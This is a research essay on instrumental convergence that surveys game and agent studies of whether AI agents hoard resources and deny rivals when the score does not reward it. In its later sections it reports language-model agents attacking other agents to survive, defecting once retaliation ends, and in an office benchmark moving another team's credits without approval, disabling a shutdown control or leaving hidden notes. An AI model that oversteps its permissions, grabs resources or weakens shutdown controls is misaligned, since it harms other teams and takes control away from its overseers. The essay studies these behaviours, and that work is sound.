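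The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies. At the time, it scored the resulting positions with values people had set by hand, for things like keeping bishops and opening lines of attack. A programmer added a reward for every step the king took up the board. When the engine searched only a few moves ahead, it pushed the king forward immediately. When it searched further, to the programmer's annoyance, it spent most of the game attacking the opponent and advanced the king only late, once the way was safe.

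The result looks like a textbook case of convergence. A king can't legally step onto a square that an enemy piece attacks, so removing enemy pieces opens the king's path, and an engine has to look some way ahead to discover this. The engine also worked by search and hand-set values, so its behaviour can't be a habit from training.

But the programmer remembered removing everything from the evaluation except the king's progress and checkmate, which kept its infinite value. Checkmating the opponent was therefore worth more than any number of steps by the king. A deeper search finds more checkmates, so this engine would attack more at greater depth even if the king's progress played no part in its choices. Being checkmated remained infinitely bad, which gave the engine a direct reason to keep its king safe at home. The engine may have attacked to help its king advance or simply to win, and the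 games don't show which.

The evidence is also thin because the programmer was recalling work from eight years earlier and was hazy about the details. In a sample game, the engine seemed to no longer value most pieces accurately but still protected its queen. The programmer guessed that this was because the queen was strong enough to help the king advance. That would be an example of an agent keeping a resource for an unrelated goal, but the queen is also the most useful piece for checkmate, which could explain why the engine protected it.

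A clean version would give checkmate no value for either side. The game would stop at checkmate and the score would stand. Being checkmated would still be bad for an engine whose king had rows left to climb, but only because the climb would end. Checkmating the opponent too early would be a mistake for the same reason. An engine that kept capturing pieces but delayed checkmate until its king had reached the last row would show instrumental behaviour that the old goal couldn't explain.

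Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the reward would also need to count each new row only once. Otherwise the engine could build a fortress and move its king back and forth inside it forever. The evaluation should contain no other terms, and the researcher should confirm this by checking that extra pieces don't change a position's score.

A test of this objection has to choose the opponent as carefully as the reward. An engine of this kind assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it, so an engine rewarded for advancing its king plans against an enemy trying to stop the king. Critics would be right to say that this puts the conflict back into the rules. A fairer test would have the engine plan against a player with some other aim, such as moving a knight to a corner, and would record how many pieces each side kept and captured at several search depths.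 Repeating the test with a range of goals, fixed in advance, would show whether the results for the king goal are typical.

### What remains of the objection

One version of the objection is that agents hoard because they are rewarded for resources. This is wrong for chess, where AlphaZero got no reward for pieces but still came to value them much as human players do. In Dota 2, the agent rewarded only for winning or losing makes the objection doubtful, but the evidence is incomplete without figures for gold.

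The surviving version of the objection is that agents hoard because the rules make resources a means to victory. Stephenson and colleagues unintentionally support it. They trained programs to predict how well each preference would do from the keywords that describe a game's rules, and tested them on games left out of the training. An agent that always chose the preference recommended by the best of these programs would win 71.03 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.09 per cent for one that always preferred more pieces. Perfect choices would give about 78.7 per cent. A game's rules therefore carry a lot of information about whether pieces are worth having, as critics would expect.

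However, preferring more pieces was a good default across hundreds of board games with different victory conditions, so critics go too far if they conclude that hoarding is peculiar to the games AI researchers chose. Losing chess is an exception, but someone had to construct it with compulsory captures. In all of this evidence, though, someone decided beforehand what the resources would be good for. The evidence also includes no clear case of an agent holding more than it needed. AlphaZero sacrificed pieces when that helped it win, and OpenAI Five spent what it had.

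## Does denial depend on a zero-sum score?

In chess and under OpenAI Five's reward, a rival's loss is the agent's gain, so neither can show how an agent would treat a rival whose losses did not increase the agent's reward. To test this, researchers have changed the reward in a competitive game and built games in which each agent scores only its own points.

### Pong with nine different rewards

In the early video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each paddle its own neural network and trained the two together. A player who missed always lost 1, and the player who scored received ρ, which the researchers set at nine values from +1 to −1. The two rewards for each point therefore added up to ρ − 1,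 so the game was zero-sum only at ρ = 1. At ρ = −1, both players lost 1 whenever the ball went out of play.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (zero-sum) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
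| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The player who just scored must press a button to restart the game. If it never chooses to, one of the random moves built into every agent's play restarts the game after a little over 400 frames.

The game's mechanics were the same at both extremes, and the agents behaved as a critic would predict. At ρ = 1 they served quickly and tried to get the ball past each other. At ρ = −1 they put off serving, since a new point could only lower their reward, and then hit the ball straight across the screen, often hundreds of times.

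The intermediate settings support the objection less clearly. At ρ = 0.5 the players together lost half a point each time the ball went out, so the game was no longer zero-sum, but they hit the ball about as often as at ρ = 1 and served nearly as quickly. They competed because scoring was rewarded, and whether the rewards added up to zero made little difference.

When ρ was negative, a player lost points by scoring, yet rallies stayed short until ρ reached −0.75. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that their learning algorithm, which overestimates future rewards, delayed cooperation. The incentives may also have contributed. At ρ = −0.5, a player lost 1 point when it missed and 0.5 when its rival missed, so a player who expected the rally to end soon was better off if the rival missed. Individual rallies varied widely in length even at the bottom of the table, where the averages are long. In some,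 both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and could keep the ball going almost indefinitely, while in others a player soon missed.

Pong has a more basic limit as evidence. The agent is rewarded directly for making its opponent miss, so Pong can't show whether an agent would harm a rival as a means to something else.

### Hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek comes closer to such a test, because its agents can keep useful objects from each other but get no reward for doing so. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Each game began with a preparation period in which the seekers could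 not move and no agent received a reward. Agents could lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked it could unlock it.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything. Much later, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box, including the ones they did not need.

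When the hiders locked a spare box, they denied it to the seekers without hoarding it, since they made no use of it themselves. In a simpler arena, where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their own room and blocked the doors, which both hoarded the ramp and denied it to the seekers.

Baker and colleagues also tried a version with food, in which the seekers earned 3 for each pellet that one of them collected and the hiders lost the same amount. While the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall off as much of the food as possible instead. The hiders could not gain from the food, so they were acting only to reduce the seekers' reward.

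Critics can fairly cite all of this. The agents worked out their own methods, but every version gave the two teams opposing rewards for the contest, so the experiments don't show what the hiders would have done if the seekers' success had not lowered the hiders' reward.

### Gathering

The game Gathering does not have a zero-sum score. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) placed two agents on a small grid where apples grow. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for the hits or the removal, so each agent's score depends only on the apples it collects.

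The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed away. They trained a pair of agents under each combination for 40 million steps and recorded how often each agent fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer and when a tagged rival stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

Whether removing a rival benefits an agent depends on how long the rival is gone and how fast apples grow back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and one apple grows back every four steps. Alone, the agent gets 0.25 apples per step, and with an equally good rival it gets half that. Removing the rival for 25 steps gains the agent about 3.1 apples. If aiming takes ten steps, the agent loses the chance to pick about 1.3 apples. If the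 rival were gone for only five steps, the gain would be about 0.6 apples, less than the loss from aiming. Now suppose two apples grow back every step. Both agents can already pick as fast as possible, so removing the rival gains nothing and the agent still loses the apples it could have picked while aiming.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted future rewards less also tagged more, probably because tagging yields extra apples only after the rival has gone. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to tag. This is what the convergent reading predicts for an instrumental goal, and it is evidence against a general tendency to harm rivals. It is weaker evidence against the habit reading, because the researchers trained new agents for each setting and never moved an agent from scarcity to plenty.

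The researchers then matched agents that had learned to be aggressive and agents that had learned to be peaceful against each other. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both do better if both are peaceful than if both are aggressive. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got. Under this scoring, denial lowered the pair's total reward, which cannot happen when the rewards always add up to zero.

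In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks tagged more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together, and cooperation is the harder skill. There the larger networks cooperated more. Greater capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was harder, which in Gathering was denial. The extra tagging therefore may not show that more capable agents are more inclined to denial.

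### Keeping others out of a commons

In a two-player game, an agent that removes its rival gets the whole benefit, but in a larger group everyone left shares it, so an agent might be expected to leave the tagging to others. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested twelve agents on a larger map in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples there grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing an apple at each step if more than four apples are close to it, and no chance if there are none, so agents that strip an area ruin it for the rest of the game. A single hit with the beam removes a player for 25 steps, again with no reward or penalty for either player.

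For about the first 900 games of training, the agents wandered around, collected apples and quickly learned not to use the beam, which brought them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned that tagging another agent when few apples were left saved apples for themselves. As training continued, they tagged each other with more and more apples still on the map.

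Late in training, an agent that tagged collected more than one that didn't, however many of the others tagged, so tagging had not become a useless habit when it spread to easier conditions. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had refrained. Tagging still helped the group, because with fewer agents on the map at any moment, the apples had time to recover. The total harvest rose slightly above its level at the start of training. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

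In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest there without exhausting the apples. It collected more apples than the others, who depleted most of the rest of the map. The agent denied the others access in order to hoard, in the sense of controlling a supply, although it held no surplus beyond the apples that kept its patch productive.

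The shape of the map also mattered. When all the agents could tag and walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls. Where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up with the early winner.

### Whether scarcity is a rule too

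A critic can answer that scarcity and the beam are also rules. The designers chose how quickly apples grow back and how long a tagged player stays away. The agents had eight possible actions, and the beam was the only one designed to act on another player. They could not trade, promise or complain. Perolat and colleagues point out that people who share a resource bargain and appeal to officials, which their agents could not do. If the beam is the only way to deal with a rival, it is not surprising that agents learn to use it.

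The reply is correct, but a critic who makes it gives up the claim that an agent denies its rival because the score turns the rival's loss into its own gain. In Gathering, the score does not reward an agent for its rival's loss, and the agents still learned denial. The critic's remaining claim is that agents deny when something in their situation makes it useful, which defenders of the convergent reading also believe.

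The remaining dispute is over how often situations have the necessary features. In both apple games, the agents wanted the same limited supply, and removing a rival left more for the others and took only a little time. Limited supplies are common outside games, but easy ways of removing a competitor are less common because people have laws, police and the ability to hit back. The apple games have no laws or police, and a removed agent cannot hit back until it returns to the map.

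The agents in these games also all had the same goal. An agent that didn't care about apples would have had no reason to drive others away from them. The convergent reading is the broader claim that agents with unrelated goals will still tend to interfere with each other.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

To test that broader claim, researchers extended POWER, the average value of a state over many possible goals, to two agents. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) used a maze of 31 cells, with agent H standing for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. Harris and Suo drew each agent's goal independently at random, as a reward between 0 and 1 for every state of the maze. H first learned the best policy for its goal. They then froze that policy, and A learned the best policy for its own goal against it. They chose this order because they expect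 a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people will seem to stand still.

They repeated this for many pairs of goals, then computed each state's POWER for each agent. The formula is the same as for a single agent, except that each agent's return also depends on the other agent's policy and the average is over pairs of goals.

They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A correlation of 1 would mean that the states best for one agent were always best for the other, and −1 that they were always worst for it. They used a short horizon (γ = 0.1), with agents hardly looking beyond their next step, and a long one (γ = 0.99), with agents looking about a hundred steps ahead. They also tested one version in which the agents could stand in the same cell and another in which they could not, so one could block the other's way.

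| | Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | Long horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although their goals were unrelated. Blocking weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents. Both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each restricted the other's next move, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The conflict grew stronger for far-sighted agents, where A had the most POWER in states that let it trap H in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner.

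Harris and Suo noticed that the value of trapping H appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead. They describe this as an impression from trying different discount factors and did not publish the figures. The pattern matches Gathering, where agents that discounted the future less tagged more.

These values are computed, and nobody counted how often A actually trapped H. A high POWER for a state means that an agent with a randomly chosen goal would do well from there on average, not that any particular agent would go there.

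A larger difficulty is that each agent's goal, though independent of the other agent's goal, depends on where the other agent stands. Each state of the maze is a pair of positions with its own reward, so when A moves, H faces a different set of rewards, even if H has not moved and A is nowhere near. If each agent's goal had depended only on its own position, neither agent could have affected the other in the version without blocking, and the correlation would have been zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore come entirely from goals that depend on the other agent's position.

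Trapping H may be valuable partly for the same reason, since an AI that controls the human's position controls more of what its own reward depends on. A critic could say this puts the conflict back into the reward. A defender could answer that many real goals depend on what other people do. The experiments are better evidence that conflict can arise without opposed goals than that it usually does, and they cover one small maze and an opponent that cannot adapt.

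### Selection by rank

A game that scores players only on their own points can still reward spite if its organisers choose winners by rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, describes a hypothetical tournament in which programs sometimes get the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, undetected and without losing any themselves. A program built only to get a high total has no reason to do this. If the top-ranked program gets a prize, a program competing for it always has a reason, because the opponent may then fall below it in the ranking. Such a program would even give up a few of its own points to do this. With two entrants the contest becomes fully zero-sum, and the incentive weakens as more enter, since a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival.

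Biologists had worked out a similar result for evolution. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea to finite populations and showed that a player using a stable strategy acts partly to reduce its competitors' payoffs, and more so in smaller populations.

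Selection can favor spite in a small population because it compares each individual with the others, and one individual can noticeably lower the others' average. The arithmetic is the same as for a score that subtracts the average of an agent's rivals. In a population of N, a member that gives up c to make another member lose d improves its relative position only if d is more than (N − 1) × c. In a population of fifty, the other member must lose more than 49 times what the spiteful one gives up, and in an infinite population no loss is large enough. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. When selection was strong and prejudice among the players exceeded a critical level, spite was less common in a population of 100 than in one of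 10 or 20.

A large population does not always remove the incentive, because selection may compare only a few individuals at a time. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) point out in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that the usual equations for evolution rule out spite because they measure each strategy against the whole population. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. A training scheme that sets two agents against each other and copies the winner would be local in this sense, so the relevant N would be 2 whatever the size of the population.

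Making cooperation more valuable can strengthen the incentive to deny. An agent that refuses to cooperate gives up its own share, c, and deprives its partner of d. The more cooperation is worth to the partner, the more likely d is to exceed (N − 1) × c. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023) discusses a similar finding by Forber and Smead and argues that the problem shrinks in some cases where costs and benefits reinforce each other.

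Designers of game agents often use this sort of selection in population-based training, where they train many agents at once and periodically replace weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 50 agents that played in groups of five. One of its games, Harvest, resembles the commons game, except that each tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim. By the condition above, a tag slightly improves the tagger's relative score, since 50 is slightly more than 49 times 1.

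Besides their apples, the agents received an internal reward that depended on how well each player was doing, and the formula for it evolved. When each agent had its own formula and was selected on its individual score, the formulas tended to evolve selfishly. In Harvest, these agents also tagged more than agents that shared a formula based on recent rewards, which had been selected for raising the whole group's total. This is what we would expect if selection by individual success encouraged spite, but Wang and colleagues don't describe it that way. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because agents that shared a formula based on expected future rewards also tagged more than the recent-rewards group, even though their formula was selected for the group's total too. Some of the tagging may have protected apples.

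In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that such training could make an agent spiteful, meaning that it wants to frustrate others as an end in itself. The taggers in Gathering need not have wanted that. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, harming the others reliably improves an agent's chances, and it may come to value the harm itself. This applies the habit reading to denial. Macé and colleagues offer no experiment, but the mechanism resembles the one that led agents to collect useless keys.

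They suggest selecting agents on their absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. For tournaments, Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each program play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. A program then can't improve its ranking by harming an opponent. However, each program meets only about half as many opponents, so the results are weaker evidence of how good it is.

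Competition for rank does not explain the tagging in Gathering or in the commons game. In both games, each agent learned separately, with the apples it collected as its reward, and the researchers did not choose which agents to copy by whether they outscored others.

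## What language-model agents do when the score does not reward it

In Gathering and the commons game, agents learned to tag each other over millions of steps of play. A language model can play such a game without any training in it. A researcher describes the situation and the available actions in words, the model replies with an action, and a program carries it out and describes the result. If the model attacks a rival, it did not learn to do so from the game's reward. But it may have learned the behaviour from the human writing it was trained on or from its developer's further training.

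### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal and kept no score. They built a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. An agent uses 1 unit of energy when it stands still and 2 when it moves. A cell with food gives 50, and an agent whose energy runs out dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The researchers listed these options without asking the agents to survive or collect anything.

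Some agents built up large stores anyway. When food was plentiful and GPT-4o-mini agents could neither attack nor share, most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a substantial minority collected much more first. In another run, an agent with 343 units and ten food sources in view stood still, even though it had recorded that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation". The agent held a surplus, but its behavior doesn't look like a drive to gather.

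To test aggression, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They tested every model with the standard instructions and again with one sentence added: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of runs with the standard instructions and 16.7 per cent with the added sentence.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many runs these percentages come from. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, however, and the averages and spreads they give for sharing fit six runs exactly. In numbers of runs, the results are:

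| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six runs allow only loose conclusions. Even if the extra sentence made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap as large as five against one would appear about 8 per cent of the time, and with eight models there were eight chances for such a gap. A model that attacks in 30 per cent of such situations would go six runs without attacking about 12 per cent of the time, so a single result of zero attacks is weak evidence. The evidence on the two Claude models is stronger because together they went 24 runs without an attack, which a model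 that attacked one time in ten would do only 8 per cent of the time.

Five of the eight models never attacked the other agent, which is a difficulty for the convergent reading. That reading predicts an attack here, because an agent needs to stay alive whatever its purpose. Killing the other agent could only postpone death, since twenty units of energy last an agent about twenty steps if it stands still, and the victim's energy would add about twenty more. But the standard instructions mention food on the grid, so an agent could reasonably have hoped to find some in the extra time.

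### Calling it a game

The extra sentence changed nothing about energy, food or death, so an attack was exactly as useful with it as without it. Masumori and Ikegami conclude from GPT-4o's drop that its attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct and not an attempt to play well. They read the Gemini results as more mixed. (Their text and their table disagree about Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the table, its attacks disappeared when the researchers called the situation a game, while the text has it the other way round.)

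The drop is hard to reconcile with the view that language models attack because they learned from their training text that games reward attacking. If that were so, the word "game" should have made GPT-4o more aggressive. A simpler explanation is that a model with no stated goal has to infer its situation from the wording, and one sentence can change what it infers. The attack rate would then depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

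A second experiment gives another reason to doubt that the models have a survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the way led through poison that would soon kill them. A drive to survive should show up in both experiments, but attacking did not reliably go with avoiding the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its runs, yet crossed the poison as instructed in all six. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked, yet crossed in only two runs of six. GPT-4o's behavior fits a survival instinct best, since it attacked in five runs and crossed in two.

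### Apples that count only for the eater

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and gave them a stated objective. Five agents share an orchard for up to 400 steps, and each scores only the apples it eats. A picked tree grows a new apple only while other apples still hang nearby. Agents can also "zap" each other, which sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. Agents are told that nobody gains or loses points from a zap. They cannot talk to each other, but they play five trials on the same map and carry notes from one to the next.

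Eight models each played in teams of five copies, and every team ate the orchard bare before the trial ended. To check that the score rewards this kind of gathering, the researchers told some GPT-6 Luna agents to care only about their own points and others to care about the group. The selfish agents earned more, regardless of how many of the others cared about the group. The bare orchards are therefore not evidence of hoarding beyond what the score rewards.

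Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote itself the rule "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile, because the others stripped the patches anyway. When Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside four other models, it gave up restraint and its score fell to their level. An agent that gathered out of habit would be unlikely to start with restraint and then drop it once rivals made it useless.

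Zapping is the better test of denial because it earns nothing directly, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often agents did it. Their published records contain two examples. In the first trial, a GPT-6 Sol agent zapped a rival at step 10, when the trees still held nearly all their apples, and within 40 steps two other agents had hit it. Agents trained from scratch in Gathering did not learn to tag when apples were that plentiful. In the mixed team, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent noted that zapping the rival who was stripping the patches "once or twice did not stop it". That agent was using denial to protect a supply, as the agents in the commons game did. The instructions list zapping as one of five things an agent might be working on, which may have prompted some of the early firing.

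### Programs that fight for nothing

A language model can also write the program that plays the game. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write one for Gathering. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model revised it three times using feedback on its performance. In one condition the model saw only the average score per agent, while in the other it also saw measures of equality, of how long the apples lasted, and of "peace", meaning how many agents were still in play.

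Agents cannot raise the average score in this arrangement by keeping apples from each other, because one copy of the program gains what another loses. Apples return after 25 steps whatever the agents do, so removing rivals doesn't help the supply recover, and every shot uses up a step. Yet Gallego found that models shown only the average wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted actions, while models shown the extra measures wrote programs that split the map into territories and never fired.

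In Gathering, the two kinds of program earned nearly the same. Gemini's teams collected 4.58 apples per step with the average alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53. The combat rules brought no measurable benefit, so neither the score nor their usefulness explains why the models wrote them. The beam may have led the models to treat the game as a fight. Gallego also supplied ready-made functions, including one that aimed the beam, while the name of the "peace" measure strongly suggests avoiding combat.

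### A town where cash wins fights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, come closest to counting surplus. They simulated a town of 25 GPT-4o residents who earn cash in three factories and need about one unit a day to live. They define power-seeking as action aimed mainly at control, influence or "surplus resources beyond what is required for short-term survival". GPT-5 read the logs three days at a time and counted such actions. The researchers checked 30 of these three-day stretches by hand and found no errors.

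The definition is broader than surplus holding, because cash beyond daily needs has an obvious use in this town. A resident can attack another, and the chance of success depends on how much cash each has:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

An attacker with as much cash as its victim has a 50 per cent chance of success, and one with two units more has a chance of about 88 per cent. A successful attack removes the victim from the town and gives the attacker all its cash, while a failed attack carries no penalty. The researchers also told every resident that more cash would make it stronger in attacks. A critic could cite this as a very clear case of rules that reward hoarding and denial.

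The experiment varied what the residents valued. Some were told that they "value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes", and all were firmly instructed to stay in character. Power-seeking and betrayal rose among the residents told to value power. This shows that GPT-4o can play a role, but it is little evidence of what the model does by default. The ordinary town, where residents were assigned no values, is more useful evidence. There, about 90 per cent of the acts that GPT-5 labelled as either cooperation or betrayal were cooperation, compared with about 70 per cent when residents valued power. GPT-4o usually attacked when it was starving beside a single stranger, but it mostly cooperated in a community where it had work, neighbours and several days of savings, although attacks were free there.

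### Cooperation on instruction

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that language models tend to cooperate in general-sum games. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. An agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns:

2x / (x + y) − x

If each agent plays its best reply to the other, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they split the resource in the same way and earn 0.9 each. But each then has an incentive to bid more, because the best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 and cuts the rival's earnings to 0.35.

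The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, behaved differently under different prompts. When the researchers told them to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on bids of 0.5. When the researchers asked for the highest total over several rounds and offered no advice, the agents changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on how they started. They cooperated reliably under a third prompt, which explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together. It also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a rival that did the same and punish one that did not. These results show that the models can carry out a cooperative strategy described to them, but not that they tend to cooperate.

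The agents also seemed to cooperate for their own gain. In a second game, two producers earn the most in total if each makes 3.75 units, while selfish play leads to 5 each. One agent kept to 3.75 until the last two rounds, then raised its output to 4.5 and finally to 5.25, when its rival could no longer retaliate. The agents took more when doing so raised their own profit, and nothing in these games suggests that they lowered a rival's profit for its own sake.

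### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Most of these studies list attacking as one of a handful of moves. *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, instead gives agents ordinary office work, which they do by typing commands into a computer. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the policy documents usually forbid. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval, gaining a resource by depriving that team of it. In other tasks, the shortcut disables a shutdown control or leaves hidden notes for later sessions.

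Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers checked the state of the computer after each run instead of relying on the agent's account. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not take it in any run.

Some of the 86 broke no rule, because the policy permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The researchers published the differences between versions in percentage points, and together with the total these determine the count for each version to within three runs:

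| Version | Shortcut | Official procedure | Does the shortcut help? | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Works | Yes | 3 to 6 |
| Blocked | Forbidden | Fails | Yes | 36 to 39 |
| Permitted and useful | Permitted | Works | Yes | 16 to 19 |
| Permitted and useless | Permitted | Works | No | 0 to 3 |

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Agents usually tried the official procedure first and used the shortcut when it failed. In the blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 cut its own team's services, was still 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. The benchmark records whether an agent takes credits but not how many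 it takes beyond its need, so it can't measure surplus holding.

The policy permits the shortcut in two versions of the task, one where it is useful and one where it is not, so willingness to break rules can't explain a difference in use between them. Agents that took shortcuts out of habit would take them about equally often in both. The agents tested rarely used the useless shortcut, and did so 7.6 percentage points less often than the useful one. This favours the convergent reading over the habit reading, at least for these models and tasks. GPT-OSS-20B did worse on a similar test in its maze, where it picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs.

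The blocked version, however, gives the convergent reading only limited support. Agents left the shortcut alone in more than 80 per cent of those runs, although it was the only way to finish the task. Like Thorstad, who wouldn't rob a bank, most of the agents seem to have given weight to something besides the task. Small changes to the instructions also made shortcuts less common. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy and an official way of reporting them each reduced this to 4 of 18.

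A defender of the rules-only reading can point out that the assigned task in effect rewarded the shortcut, and that the researchers built the blocked version so that only the shortcut would work. This is the surviving form of the objection, that agents seek resources because someone has made them a means to the goal. But the tasks were not contests, so no rival stood to lose when the agent succeeded.

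### Imitation as a rival explanation

Language models first learn by predicting text, which includes many stories of famine, shipwreck and war, as well as guides to games in which players loot and kill. A starving agent beside a weaker one may do what a character in such a story would do. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that their agents' behaviour comes from survival reasoning in human writing, but they leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or pattern matching.

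If a model attacks without a score reward because it is imitating human writing, the attack is not a product of the game's rules, but it isn't independent evidence for convergence either. People have long lived with scarcity and rivals, and they write about it. A model's imitation of them would be evidence that taking resources has been useful to humans, which is not in dispute. This explanation also differs somewhat from the habit reading, which concerns moves that once raised the agent's own reward. A model can learn from text to write about an attack, and later to choose one, even if attacking has never helped it.

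Several of the results look like imitation. GPT-4o's aggression depended heavily on one sentence that did not change the situation. One attacker in the same experiment sent its victim a message that sounds like dialogue: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." The agent that wrote about accumulating energy sounded like a forager but stood still. The combat rules in Gallego's programs did nothing that the score could reward.

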